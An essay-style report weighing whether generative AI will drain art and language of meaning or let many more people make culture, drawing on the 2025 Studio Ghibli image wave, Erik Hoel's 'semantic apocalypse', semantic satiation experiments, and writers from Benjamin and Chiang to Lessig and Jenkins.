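# Whether generative AI leads to cultural nihilism or to democratised cultural production

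## The question and its terms

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, sound or video on request. Since it first reached a mass public in 2022, writers have disagreed about how it will affect culture. Some expect a glut of works that will leave art and language meaning little to anyone. Others expect that far more people will make pictures, songs and stories, including people who never learned to draw or play. Still others think the outcome depends on who controls the software and the channels that distribute works.

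A few days in March 2025 illustrate most of this dispute. On 25 March OpenAI added a new image generator to its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) described a tool that could work in many styles and transform pictures that users uploaded. People soon used it to redraw family photographs and internet jokes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded and that made *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. The system crashed under the demand, according to the University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reported that over 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week, a count that includes all images, not only the Ghibli ones.

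Many people enjoyed ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images. "Today is a great internet day," one user wrote (Euronews, 2025). In *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images*, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) spoke to Janu Lingeswaran, an entrepreneur living near Aachen, who had uploaded a photo of his cat Mali and received a picture close to Miyazaki's style. He fell in love with the result and was thinking of hanging it on the wall.

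Others were appalled, for different reasons. The artist Karla Ortiz, who is suing the makers of other image generators, told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was exploiting Ghibli's name, work and reputation to promote a product. The Daily Dot quoted a user who asked readers to imagine being Miyazaki, spending decades on a tender style and then seeing it "sloppified by linear algebra". A licence and a fee would partly answer Ortiz's complaint but not the user's, which is about what happens to a style once anyone can imitate it in a minute.

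Opponents also circulated Miyazaki's remark that AI animation was "an insult to life itself", which he made in 2016 about a different system, not about the pictures of 2025. He had just watched a demonstration in which a writhing body dragged itself along by its head, and it made him think of a disabled friend. He added that he would never want the technology in his work, so there is little doubt about his general view.

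### From a request to a picture

In *The Possibilities of "Good" Generative AI in the Cultural and Creative Industries*, Miltner and Highfield describe generative models as programs that find patterns in their training data and imitate them in new work. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on data from LAION-5B, a free dataset of almost six billion images, each paired with text. During training, the program repeatedly predicts some part of this material, measures its error, and adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better.

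Generative programs differ in what they predict. A text generator estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, adds a likely one to the text and repeats the process. Many image generators use diffusion instead. During training, developers add random speckle, or noise, to pictures, and the program learns to estimate that noise so it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps, each guided by a written request. The model behind the Ghibli wave worked more like a text generator. According to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it predicts each part of an image from the parts it has already made.

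The request for the picture of Lingeswaran's cat consisted of a photograph and a few words. The photograph made the model more likely to produce a cat resembling Mali, and the word "Ghibli" made it more likely to use the outlines and colours that had accompanied that name in training. OpenAI had trained the model on online images and text together, so it had learned to associate a studio's name with a look. The University of Sydney article calls such systems "style engines". The phrase is apt because a style is a regularity across many pictures, and training extracts regularities. It is unclear whether OpenAI had a licence for any Ghibli material. The company did not answer when O'Brien and Parvini asked.

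Training a large model is expensive, but the developer pays for that upfront, and each picture afterwards takes little computing. In April 2025 OpenAI charged software developers roughly $0.02, $0.07 or $0.19 for a square image, depending on quality, so a thousand medium-quality pictures came to about $70. People with free ChatGPT accounts paid nothing and waited up to a minute. The price per million units of image data has since dropped from $40 to $30 on OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, but models use different numbers of units per picture, so the price of a picture may not have fallen by 25%. The number of images has grown, and by September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion a week with OpenAI's image models, including through other firms' products, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

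The contrast is sharper when measured in human labour. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, published two days after the launch, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel compared a scene that had taken a Ghibli artist 15 months with a version he had prompted in 30 seconds. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since it puts a single image beside a scene from an animated film, and Hoel thought the copy lacked the original's complexity and chaos. Even after a very generous correction, the gap is huge. Meanwhile, a person still needs about as long as before to look at a picture, and has the same number of hours to do it in.

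### Where a work gets its value

Cultural production includes making, selecting and circulating works such as books, pictures, songs and films. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) argued that artists do not produce a work's value alone. According to *Fields of Cultural Production* (Kirchberg and Zembylas, 2025), he saw artists as working inside a "field", a network of positions whose occupants compete for money, prestige and the right to say what counts as good. Bourdieu located the source of value in "the field of production as a universe of belief", where publishers, critics and audiences come to believe in an artist's creative power and this belief gives the work its value.

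His main example was French literature in the second half of the nineteenth century. Writers for the popular theatre could earn a great deal but had little artistic standing, while poets had the most standing and earned next to nothing. Prestige tended to shrink as the audience grew, and an experimental writer who became popular risked losing other writers' respect.

If Bourdieu is right, an image generator multiplies one ingredient of culture and leaves the others roughly unchanged. People generated seven hundred million pictures in a week, and hardly any can have passed through an editor, a curator or a critic. His theory also suggests that the backlash came from admirers of Ghibli who were losing a badge of good taste. That explanation seems weak, because millions of people already loved Ghibli's films, and admiring them conferred little distinction. It fits Hoel's worry in The Intrinsic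 Perspective especially badly, because he was writing about a film that his small children choose every weekend, and they are not defending a position in a field. A follower of Bourdieu could reply that somebody introduced the children to that film, and that critics and parents had decided long before that it was worth showing. Even so, people's attachment to a work may need a field to get started and still be more than a bid for status.

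In this report, "cultural nihilism" means a condition in which people no longer find works worth caring about or worth telling apart. The phrase is not an established technical term. The older word "nihilism" owes most of its significance to Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote in a notebook of 1887 that it means the highest values lose their value and the question "why?" goes unanswered. He thought Europe had brought this on itself, because Christianity taught people to prize truthfulness, which eventually undermined their Christian belief and left the values based on it without support.

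People who worry about cultural nihilism today fear the result Nietzsche described but give it a different cause. Hoel, for instance, fears that repetition of close-enough imitations will make the originals lose their meaning. That loss would come from oversupply, which has no part in Nietzsche's account of a value undermining itself. Nietzsche also allowed for an active nihilism that clears away old values before people create new ones, so even if the old reasons for caring about art collapsed, the loss would not have to be permanent.

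Hating AI pictures is not nihilism under this definition, because a person who is angry at a fake Ghibli picture still cares about the real ones and can still tell them apart, or at least wants to.

### The word "slop"

The usual insult for such pictures is "AI slop", which means AI-made content that people see as low in effort, quality or meaning, and that is usually produced in bulk. The term seems to have started as slang on forums such as 4chan and Hacker News after image generators appeared in 2022, and to have competed with "AI garbage" and "AI pollution". The British programmer Simon Willison promoted it on his blog in May 2024, but noted that others had used it first. By the end of that year it was common in headlines, and both Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society made "slop" their word of the year for 2025.

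Nobody has defined "slop" precisely. Cody Kommers and five co-authors, writing in January 2026, thought a precise definition impossible and listed typical features instead: slop looks competent on the surface, takes far less effort to make than it appears to, and is easy to mass-produce. Mali's portrait has all of these features, and its owner adores it. Kommers and his co-authors do allow for slop so personal that it interests only one person or a few friends. That may describe the portrait, but then calling something slop no longer tells us whether it is worth having. Some people call any AI image slop, whatever its quality. The curator Francesco D'Isa objects to the term altogether, because he thinks most human culture has always been slop and the works people remember are the small part that survived.

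D'Isa has a point about the past, but the forgotten novels of 1880 were far fewer than the billions of works that now appear each week. The popularity of the insult is mildly reassuring about nihilism, because people who had given up telling works apart would have no use for it.

### Four kinds of democratisation

"Democratisation" covers at least four things. Access to tools means more people can make a work. Access to audiences means more people's work gets seen, read or heard. Access to income means more people earn money from their work. Control means having a say over how the tools behave, whose work goes into them and on what terms the results circulate.

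Lingeswaran gained a tool, but nothing in his story suggests that he gained an audience beyond his household and the readers of one news report, and he was not looking for income. A medical student in India gained a tool, an audience and an income. He invented an American influencer called Emily Hart, generated her pictures with AI and, by his own account, made thousands of dollars a month through the subscription site Fanvue. He had no evident say in how the image models worked or in the rules of the sites he depended on, and any of those companies could have ended the business. By contrast, someone who downloads a freely available model such as Stable Diffusion and alters it at home has a fair amount of control over the tool but may have no viewers.

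An established artist can also lose control while newcomers gain it. OpenAI had programmed its generator to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, but told O'Brien and Parvini that it permitted "broader studio styles". Miyazaki was alive, at 84, but users could still get his style by naming his studio. Miltner and Highfield describe the wider situation as close to a monopoly, with a few organisations controlling a handful of systems and artists receiving little or nothing for the work that went into them. Free models do not fit this description neatly, but they do not give artists a way to withdraw work from a dataset either.

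### Two outcomes that can arrive together

Nihilism and democratisation can seem like opposites, but they answer separate questions. Democratisation is about how many people take part in making culture, while nihilism is about whether works still matter to people. In principle, generative AI could lead to both, either or neither.

| | People still find works worth caring about and telling apart | People largely stop doing so |
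|---|---|---|
| **Many more people take part** | Democratisation without nihilism: amateurs make more, and audiences keep finding work they love | Both at once: nearly everyone makes things, and hardly anyone minds what anyone else has made |
| **Participation stays about the same** | Little change: AI becomes one more studio tool | Nihilism without democratisation: a few companies fill the channels, and audiences drift into indifference |

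The usual framing leaves out the upper right-hand cell, and the Ghibli week offers a small example of how someone might end up there. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel reports exclaiming with delight at a Ghibli-style picture of his children reading. By the third picture it was less fun, and he expected to feel more distant from *Totoro* the next time the family watched it. Within two days he had gained a tool and lost some of his feeling for a film. He is one person, and he had been predicting this since 2019, so we can't infer from his reaction how common the experience is. It does show that the same person can experience both the gain and the loss for the same reason.

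It is harder to say how far participation and meaning conflict. If people care about a work partly because few could have made it, then wider access to AI tools could make such works mean less to them. If they care because of what the work depicts, or because a friend made it, more makers might give them more to care about. Three kinds of evidence could separate these possibilities. The first is how much buyers or anyone else value the works that AI tools add. The second is variety, since individual works can become more novel, departing further from what came before, even as a set of works becomes less diverse. The third is whether audiences who cannot tell AI-made pictures from human-made ones still want to know who made them.

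## The forecast that art and language lose their meaning

Erik Hoel fears a "semantic apocalypse", in which works and words accumulate but mean less and less to the people who encounter them. He first described it in The Intrinsic Perspective's *The semantic apocalypse* (2019), when the best-known text generator was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that could write a passable paragraph but not a story. An experimenter named Kane Hsieh had given GPT-2 the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 to continue. After some flat lines about grass and fog, it produced "Thou hast not a thousand days to tell me thou art beautiful." The line moved Hoel, and it disturbed him that its source had never loved anyone or lived through a day.

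In 2019 his objection applied to even a single machine-made work. When he listens to Hildegard of Bingen, the medieval abbess and composer, he hears longing. A model trained on her music could write liturgies that she might have written but never did, but they would not come from anyone's longing. He called such work "pure syntax", meaning form that refers to nothing.

By May 2024, in WBUR's *How AI is polluting our culture* (2024), he was also complaining about quantity and said people were drowning in "AI dream slop". His restatement of March 2025 in The Intrinsic Perspective, prompted by the Ghibli pictures, made quantity central. It has four steps:

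1. Generative models mainly imitate.
2. Imitation on a mass scale is a form of repetition.
3. Repetition drains meaning, as it does when someone says a word over and over until it sounds like noise.
4. The loss spreads from the imitations to the originals, and eventually to art as a whole.

None of these steps requires AI work to equal the best human work. Hoel said that "close-enough creations" would do the damage if there were enough of them. Showing that a generated film is worse than *My Neighbor Totoro* would therefore not refute his forecast.

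### Imitation and repetition

In 2019 Hoel described neural networks as "pattern completers, not pattern inventors". His evidence in 2025 included a short story by an unreleased OpenAI model, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had posted online. Hoel admired the phrase "a democracy of ghosts", looked it up, and found it in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*. This proves that a model can copy, but not that copying is all it can do. Models have become far more capable since GPT-2, and Hoel's phrase is no longer a good description of their limits.

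The claim that models only imitate works better as a description of how people use them. In March 2025 people asked for images in the style of Studio Ghibli rather than in a new style, and a model that can invent will still imitate when asked. Near the end of the 2019 essay, though, Hoel wonders whether human artists have only ever imitated, and quotes Mark Twain to that effect. This is awkward for his argument, because if artists have always imitated, imitation alone can't drain culture of meaning, or it would have done so long ago. The argument would then have to rest on the amount and speed of imitation.

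Whether imitation counts as repetition depends on what the viewer notices. A Ghibli-style cat and a Ghibli-style wedding share outlines and colours but not a subject. Hoel's experience at home also complicates his argument. His children know *Totoro* by heart from watching it weekly, and when he wrote the essay he still loved it too. Watching one film dozens of times is repetition in the strictest sense, and it had not spoiled the film for them. Hoel could reply that a weekly viewing is nothing like seeing hundreds of pictures in two days. That seems fair, but then the third step of his argument needs a qualification about pace, and the research he borrows from is about very fast repetition.

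### What repetition does to a word

Semantic satiation is the temporary loss of a word's felt meaning when someone repeats it many times. A century ago, the psychologist Edward Titchener described how the word "house", repeated aloud, soon sounds blank and slightly frightening.

Words often start to seem strange when people repeat them, and the effect is easy to produce. Moulin, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The the the the induction of jamais vu in the laboratory*, asked students to copy words repeatedly and to stop if they began to feel peculiar. Of 93 students, 66 stopped at least once because they felt peculiar, typically after about a minute or thirty copies. The instructions had warned them that this might happen, which probably raised the number. The students rated the strangeness at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it was noticeable but not extreme.

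Psychologists disagree about whether semantic satiation, the loss of meaning when a word is repeated, affects the perception of the word, its meaning, or the link between the two. In *Testing an associative account of semantic satiation*, Tian and Huber (2010) distinguished between these possibilities by timing how quickly people could say whether two words matched. When the label FRUIT was repeated as the first word (FRUIT–APPLE), responses gradually slowed. When the category was repeated with different words (PEAR–APPLE), people remained faster on that category than on others. They also remained faster on repeated words when they only had to match identical words and could ignore the meaning. Tian and Huber concluded that repetition weakens the link from a particular word to its meaning, while the meaning remains accessible in other ways.

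This matters for Hoel's argument because Ghibli-style pictures are different members of one category, so they resemble the items in the second experiment more than those in the first. In Tian and Huber's task, different members of a category did no harm.

Other results fit his forecast better. In *When comprehension elicits incomprehension*, Nathaniel, Thompson and colleagues (2018) had young adults watch a stream of items and press a button whenever one belonged to a given category, such as animals, red things or things connected with a picnic. No item appeared twice, yet people got worse at spotting members over time. The decline was steepest when items came quickly, and it also appeared when the researchers mixed words with pictures. This is the closest laboratory parallel to a feed full of near-copies. But performance recovered when the category changed, which is hard to reconcile with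 a loss of meaning that spreads to everything. The task also tested only whether people could recognise members of a category, so it doesn't show whether they liked them any less.

Brain recordings also suggest that repetition affects a word's meaning. Unrelated words normally produce a different electrical response from related ones. Ströberg, Andersen and Wiens (2017), in *Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation*, found in 25 people that this difference was smaller after 30 repetitions of a word than after three, even though the word's capitals and typeface kept changing. By contrast, Başoğlu (2026), in *Semantic satiation and perceiving meanings*, cites an experiment in which the slowing vanished when different voices spoke the repeated word, although later researchers suspected that listeners had simply focused on the voices. Başoğlu also points out that people rarely report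 losing a word's meaning. They report that the spelling looks wrong or that their handwriting looks odd, and something similar happens with invented words, which have no meaning to lose.

Few researchers have checked how long satiation lasts. Kuhl and Anderson (2011), in *More is not always better*, had students repeat words such as "sheep" for up to 40 seconds and later complete prompts such as "herd s___". Five or ten seconds of repetition made "sheep" a more likely answer. Forty seconds removed that advantage, and also made related words that nobody had repeated, such as "wool", less likely answers than they were after brief repetition. The effect was still present after 15 minutes. But long repetition did not reliably make words less likely answers than words the students had not seen. Wetherill (2014), in *Semantic Satiation among Lexically Ambiguous Words*, an undergraduate thesis,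 found that the effect disappeared within about a minute. In the copying experiment, students who looked back at the end of the session were no more likely to call the satiated words peculiar than words they had stopped copying for other reasons.

### From a word to a culture

Hoel writes that the semantic apocalypse follows "neuroscientifically the same steps as semantic satiation". The evidence does not support so close a match. In the laboratory, semantic satiation takes dozens of repetitions within about a minute and fades within minutes or perhaps a few hours. A cultural loss worth worrying about would have to last for years, despite breaks when people sleep, work and look at other things.

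The forecast also uses "meaning" in two senses. Someone who repeats "house" fifty times briefly loses the feeling of what the word refers to but cares no less about their house, whereas someone who is sick of Ghibli pictures still knows what they show but has stopped caring. Only the second condition resembles cultural nihilism, and satiation experiments rarely measure it. Satiation may affect more than the word itself. *The role of language in emotion* describes experiments in which repeating an emotion word such as "anger" 30 times disrupted how people processed a scowling face, though the effect lasted only seconds and involved perception more than attachment.

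The claim that AI copies cheapen the originals therefore rests mostly on testimony. Hoel says that many people report feeling this about the filter, and he quotes one of them. He had only predicted that he himself would feel distant from *Totoro* the coming weekend. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that the effect could run the other way. The reader wrote that European gourmets despaired when American fast food arrived after the war, but once it was inescapable, a younger generation went looking for farmhouse recipes, and now both kinds of food are everywhere. This is a rough account of culinary history, but the outcome it suggests is as plausible as the one Hoel predicts.

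The forecast could still hold without the comparison with satiation. People can also stop valuing something simply because it has become easy to get.

### Ultramarine, Caruso and Jerusalem

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, took up that simpler reason in a 2025 reply to Hoel, which begins with the pigment ultramarine. Medieval painters who wanted a perfect blue needed it, and it came from lapis lazuli, a stone mined in the mountains of Afghanistan. Merchants carried the stone thousands of miles, and the refined pigment cost about ten times as much as the stone. Alexander puts Europe's whole supply at roughly 30 kilograms a year, an estimate he got from the chatbot Claude. Painters saved it for the robe of the Virgin Mary, so in his telling a peasant saw that blue only in church and felt he was seeing heaven. In the nineteenth century Christian Gmelin worked out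 how to make ultramarine artificially. The French artist Yves Klein later covered entire canvases in blue, and Alexander admits he would frown and walk past one.

Alexander then applies Hoel's complaint to other cases. Hearing the tenor Enrico Caruso sing *Pagliacci* might once have been the high point of a months-long journey to Italy, but the phonograph let people hear him twenty times a day at home. Alexander dates the journey to 1890, but the opera opened in 1892. Seeing Filippo Lippi's *Madonna and Child* once required an invitation to the Medici house in Florence. Now anyone can find it on Wikipedia, though few people look. Cameras made accurate views of Paris so easy to produce that painters moved on to Impressionism and Cubism. Pilgrims who had survived the voyage to Jerusalem went into raptures there. Alexander stayed three days, found it cleaner than Benares but "not quite as cool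 as Bodh Gaya", and left for Tel Aviv.

Alexander says that some of the past losses were "genuinely bad", and he does not conclude that people always panic and culture always survives. He thinks he has lost something deep by being unable to marvel at Caruso in Naples, yet he cannot wish that nobody had invented the phonograph. He considers several things that might make up for such losses. More music might compensate for shallower experiences of it, but he would not accept a thousand pleasant one-night stands as equal to one great love affair. New art forms might replace the old, and Studio Ghibli itself depended on cheap colour and mass-produced images, but this assumes that something will always remain difficult. He asks why anything should "be non-cheap ever again" if AI surpasses every human artist and runs in a hundred thousand copies. He ends by suggesting that wonder has moved from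 single works to history itself, since people alive now are the first to talk to a generative AI, even though none of them will hear Caruso in Naples.

He also sees the problem as wider than art and language, because people adapt to every improvement, including clean water and good coffee. He expects powerful AI to make this worse by taking over the jobs, good deeds and even friendships that give people meaning.

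Alexander finds what hope he has in attention. Anyone can play a Mozart symphony tonight and listen closely to it. The English essayist G. K. Chesterton maintained that the thousandth sunset could be as beautiful as the first, and Alexander came to suspect that Chesterton was accurately reporting what he saw. Small children enjoy the same book this way every night. Adults may learn to do so through meditation or, he says, five milligrams of psilocybin. If *Totoro* no longer moves someone, he calls that "a skill issue". He does not offer this as a policy, because some people will lack the skill, and he supports Hoel's search for a society-wide answer.

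His cases are good evidence against the last step of Hoel's argument. People still cared about colour after blue pigment became cheap, and they still loved songs after recordings arrived. Each time, they lost a particular intensity of experience that had depended on rarity. The cases are less useful for judging how large that loss was, since a modern visitor to Jerusalem cannot compare his experience with a pilgrim's. Most of them also concern a greater supply of the same thing, such as identical pigment or the same voice on a disc. Photography is the closest to generative AI because it took over a job that painters had been doing, and painters responded by changing what painting was for.

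Alexander concedes more to Hoel than his tone suggests. If it takes deliberate practice to keep finding meaning in a film, most people will stop finding it, because most people don't practise. A culture could then contain a few people like Chesterton and many bored viewers.

Hoel's worry about scarcity is harder to dismiss than the comparison with satiation, but it assumes that people value a work for how hard it would be to get another as good. Some things stay scarce however good the models become. Only your sister, for example, can write you a song as your sister. In 2019 Hoel considered a version of this objection, that people still follow the chess champion Magnus Carlsen although a phone can beat him. He answered that games are contests between people, whereas with art "we actually consume the product itself". The dispute depends mainly on whether that is true of art, and two other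 writers help to examine the claim.

### Walter Benjamin and the unique work

In his 1936 essay *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, the German critic Walter Benjamin argued that a painting or statue exists in one place and carries the marks of its own history. He called the resulting authority the work's "aura", and thought it began in ritual, when people made images for temples and an image could serve its purpose even if few people saw it. A photograph of the painting can hang anywhere, but it lacks that history. Asking for the authentic original of a film makes little sense, because a film consists of copies from the start.

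Benjamin was largely hopeful about the reproduction of art, though writers who mourn the aura often cite him. Reproduction freed art from its dependence on ritual and brought it to people where they lived. He thought cinema audiences judged films with the confidence of experts. Newspapers had opened their letters pages, so readers were becoming writers, and workers played themselves in some Soviet films. But he also saw studios manufacturing a substitute aura around their stars, and fascists using the new media to let the masses express themselves while leaving property ownership unchanged.

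Hoel's family loves *Totoro*, even though, as a film, it never had an aura in Benjamin's sense. Losing the aura is therefore not the same as losing meaning. Copying may not even destroy the aura. The English critic John Berger argued in *Ways of Seeing* (1972) that reproductions give a painting a new kind of holiness because it is the original of all the copies, and the crowds in front of the *Mona Lisa* support his view.

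Generative AI may break that pattern. A postcard of the *Mona Lisa* directs people to a painting in Paris, but a Ghibli-style picture of a cat reproduces no particular work, and someone who has never heard of the studio may mistake the style for a standard filter. Berger's effect should therefore help famous originals, whose names accompany the imitations, and do little for a little-known illustrator whose style spreads without their name attached.

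### Ted Chiang and the number of choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) reaches a conclusion close to Hoel's by considering how art is made. He proposes that art "results from making a lot of choices". A writer of a ten-thousand-word story makes about ten thousand choices, consciously or not. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program must make the rest. It can average what other writers have done, which produces bland prose, or mimic one writer, which produces derivative prose. Chiang thinks artistry lies in how large and small choices fit together, so he rejects the idea that a good concept is the valuable part and the execution mere labour.

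Chiang anticipates the comparison with photography. Early cameras also seemed to leave few choices to the user, until photographers discovered how much they could vary. He doubts that a text box offers similar room for choice, but he is willing to call someone who works like the film director Bennett Miller an artist. Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his instructions, and exhibited twenty. Chiang doesn't expect companies to build tools for such people, because the companies' selling point is a lot of output for little effort.

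This concession turns a claim about what AI art is into a question about how people use the tools. Tim Boucher, who makes pictures with AI, lists on timboucher.ca what he has to decide for a single image: who is in it, their expressions, the weather, the lens, whether the colour suits the period. He adds that when his writing or painting goes well, he is hardly aware of choosing at all. Chiang had already counted unconscious choices, so this second remark doesn't answer him, but the list is a fair reply. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, likewise accepts that AI art is real but denies that it is revolutionary. But Lingeswaran decided very little when he made the picture of his cat, and most people who joined in the Ghibli week probably decided no more.

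The number of choices in a work is a doubtful measure of its artistic value, since a haiku contains fewer than a tax return. Marcel Duchamp made only a handful when he bought a urinal in 1917, signed it with a false name and submitted it to an exhibition, yet critics discussed the work for a century.

Chiang's essay also contains a better argument, which conflicts with the first. When someone says "I'm sorry", he writes, it does not matter that millions have said it before, because the apology gets its value from the person who means it. He thinks something similar holds for art. But a two-word apology involves almost no choices. If sincerity is enough there, a picture with a ten-word prompt could matter too, provided that somebody meant something by making it for somebody else. This argument gives Lingeswaran's cat a stronger claim to meaning than the first does, and it rules out the thousand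 pictures that a content farm publishes without anyone meaning them. It also contradicts Hoel's claim that people simply consume the product, since on Chiang's account they are listening to someone.

### What the forecast predicts

If Hoel is right, people's attachment to heavily imitated works should weaken relative to their attachment to comparable works that few have imitated. Researchers could follow viewers of Ghibli films and of another well-loved studio's films, and check whether those who saw or made the most Ghibli-style pictures now rewatch, recommend and enjoy Ghibli films less. If the pictures worked as advertising instead, attachment would rise with exposure.

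The loss of meaning would also have to last. Someone who tired of *Totoro* in April 2025 but loved it again by the summer had an ordinary case of overexposure. The loss would also have to spread from Ghibli to other animation, and then to painting and novels, but Nathaniel and colleagues' results suggest that a change of subject brings relief.

Falling sales per work would not be enough to show that art and language are losing their meaning, because they occur whenever the number of works grows faster than demand, even if readers love what they read as much as ever. Better evidence of nihilism would be that people stopped returning to favourites, arguing about what is good, and caring who made a work. In 2019, Hoel doubted that a "certified human" sticker would count for much, and experiments with labelled works can test this.

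He also predicted that writers would tie their fiction to real events, because a model can invent events but cannot have lived through them, and that artists might abandon the forms that are easiest to generate. He already saw the first change in Karl Ove Knausgaard's autobiographical novels, which came out before generative AI was any good, so a rise in memoir would be weak evidence for his theory. It would be much stronger evidence if poets and illustrators gave up their forms while people still wanted to read poems and look at illustrations.

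## The forecast that many more people make culture

In April 2025, while artists were still protesting about the Ghibli pictures, Sam Altman told the podcaster Varun Mayya that the democratisation of content had been "a big net win for society". He also said it had "not been a complete win", according to Geo.tv's *Altman defends AI art after Ghibli outcry, terms it 'net win'* (2025). He argued that easier tools let more people contribute, and that everyone gains from what they add.

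The argument for this forecast starts with the many people who have had an idea for a film or a song but never made it, usually because they couldn't draw or play, couldn't afford to hire someone who could, or expected a studio or publisher to turn them down. Generative AI reduces the need for skill and money. This also weakens gatekeepers, who get much of their power from cost, since a film that costs millions needs the approval of someone with millions. Furze, in *Generative AI doesn't "democratize creativity"*, quotes the journalist Matthew Hutson making this argument but rejects it. Hutson imagines someone at home experimenting with an idea for a movie without first raising money, and he expects many new voices as a result.

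Altman's latest version of this forecast is about the "idea guy", a person with a grand plan and no ability to carry it out. In an interview with Axios (2026), he compared this person to someone who has a great idea for a song and just needs "that guy with the guitar". He used to find such people ridiculous, but now he wants to invest in them. One of his examples is a game that somebody made with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is probably funny only to people who work at OpenAI, and nobody would have paid a team of programmers to build a game for a few thousand players.

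I find this the most persuasive part of his case.

A company that needs millions of customers will not make a cartoon about one family or a game about one workplace, so people who used AI to make such works would add to culture without displacing a film like *Totoro*. Axios doubted that many people would do this. In its reporters' experience, AI makes a big difference to a very small percentage of people, those who already come up with ideas and can act on them.

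Altman thinks the demand is much wider. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, he spoke of "latent creative expression demand", meaning that many people would make things if it took less work. His interviewer cited an old rule of thumb that 90% of an online community's members only look, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% make most of the material. The interviewer suggested that the rule might only reflect how hard it was to make anything, and Altman agreed. OpenAI had just released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, and Altman said that 30-something percent of its active users had made videos in the first days. In *Sora 2*, his post announcing the app, he called people "natural-born creators" and said there could be a "Cambrian explosion" of creativity, a reference to the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years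 ago. He also worried that AI video could end in a feed of addictive slop.

Some of the strongest first-hand testimony comes from people whose pain or injuries make their work physically difficult. In *The Myth of Pain and the Ableist Policing of Art*, the pseudonymous artist FACELESS (2026) rejects the idea that suffering produces art. The artist writes that severe nerve pain leaves room for nothing except wanting it to stop, and that a program that turns a thought into a finished piece without hours of physical effort is "an analgesic". Michael Cassens, a university teacher, describes a milder and temporary case in EDUCAUSE Review's *One-Handed and AI-Augmented* (2026). After shoulder surgery limited the use of his dominant arm, he used generative AI for teaching, research and software development. In a commentary on the article, Downes (2026) quotes him as saying that talking, and thinking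 through his own voice, "remained mine". Downes adds that editing AI text can take longer than writing it yourself.

Both men and women in this position may value the tools greatly, but neither account describes a beginner.

FACELESS was already an artist and Cassens was already a scholar, so their accounts show AI helping people continue their work rather than bringing new people into cultural production.

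### Sousa's neighbours and Jenkins's fans

The hope that technology would turn audiences back into makers is older than generative AI. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig set it out in *Remix* (2008). The book's first chapter begins with the composer John Philip Sousa testifying to Congress in June 1906. Sousa wanted the makers of phonograph records and player-piano rolls to pay composers. He also feared that their "infernal machines" would stop people making music for themselves. He said that when he was a boy, young people sang together outside every house on summer evenings, but that he had recently spent a summer in a large yacht harbour without hearing a single voice.

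Lessig describes the change with two terms from computing. "Read/write" permission lets a user open and alter a file, while "read-only" permission only lets them open it. Sousa's neighbours had a read/write culture because they heard songs and sang them in their own way. Lessig thinks Sousa was largely right about the twentieth century, because records and broadcasting made popular culture more professional and more concentrated than ever before. He expected home computers to reverse this by letting ordinary people cut up and recombine what they watched and heard.

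Lessig valued amateur music less for its quality than because people who play tend to love music more and understand it better. He advises anyone who wants to respect the cellist Yo-Yo Ma to try playing a cello. If he is right, more makers would mean more attentive audiences, the opposite of what Hoel fears. But people learn very little about the cello by asking an AI to generate a cello suite.

The media scholar Henry Jenkins asked what else people need besides tools. Jenkins (2006), in *Confronting the Challenges of Participatory Culture*, gives five features of a participatory culture:

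1. Barriers to artistic expression and civic engagement are relatively low.
2. People get strong support for creating things and sharing them.
3. Experienced members informally teach newcomers.
4. Members believe that their contributions matter.
5. Members feel some connection with one another, and at least care what others think of their work.

One of his examples is Heather Lawver, who at 14 founded an online school newspaper for Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, and ran it with a staff of more than 100 around the world. Cheap web publishing helped her, but she also needed colleagues and readers. Jenkins therefore treats participation as a property of a culture rather than of its technology. Generative AI lowers the barriers in the first item but by itself does nothing about the other four.

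Writers on fandom, the setting Jenkins knew best, disagree about whether AI belongs there. Lamerichs, in *Generative AI and the Next Stage of Fan Art*, treats generated images as a new stage of fan culture, and Techdirt's *How Generative AI Is Enabling More Connections With True Fans* calls programs that write stories to order for fans an "incredible democratization of creativity". Cisternino and Radillo (2025), in *(Un)Creation*, argue instead that automating the creative process is incompatible with fan cultures as scholars now understand them. Jenkins's essay suggests one reason they might be right. Fans who write stories often send drafts to "beta readers", other fans who give feedback, and both learn from the exchange. Someone who gets a complete story from AI in a minute has less reason to seek that feedback.

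### Print, photography and the player piano

Optimists often argue from precedent. Printing made books cheap, and eventually far more people read and wrote them. Photography gave portraits to families who could never have paid a painter, and later let them take their own. Self-publishing let authors sell books that publishers had rejected. Each change brought complaints about a flood of bad work, yet hardly anyone now wants to undo it, so perhaps today's complaints deserve the same scepticism. Pilati and Tartari (2025), in *Copy, Paste, Create*, place generative AI in a similar history and see it as a renewal of the participatory culture that Jenkins and Lessig described. They also point out that earlier inventions mainly affected how works were copied and distributed, while AI takes part in creating them.

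That difference weakens the argument. Printing made books cheaper to copy but no easier to write, and self-publishing let authors publish without a publisher's consent, though they still had to write the manuscript. Only photography removed much of the skill needed to make the work itself.

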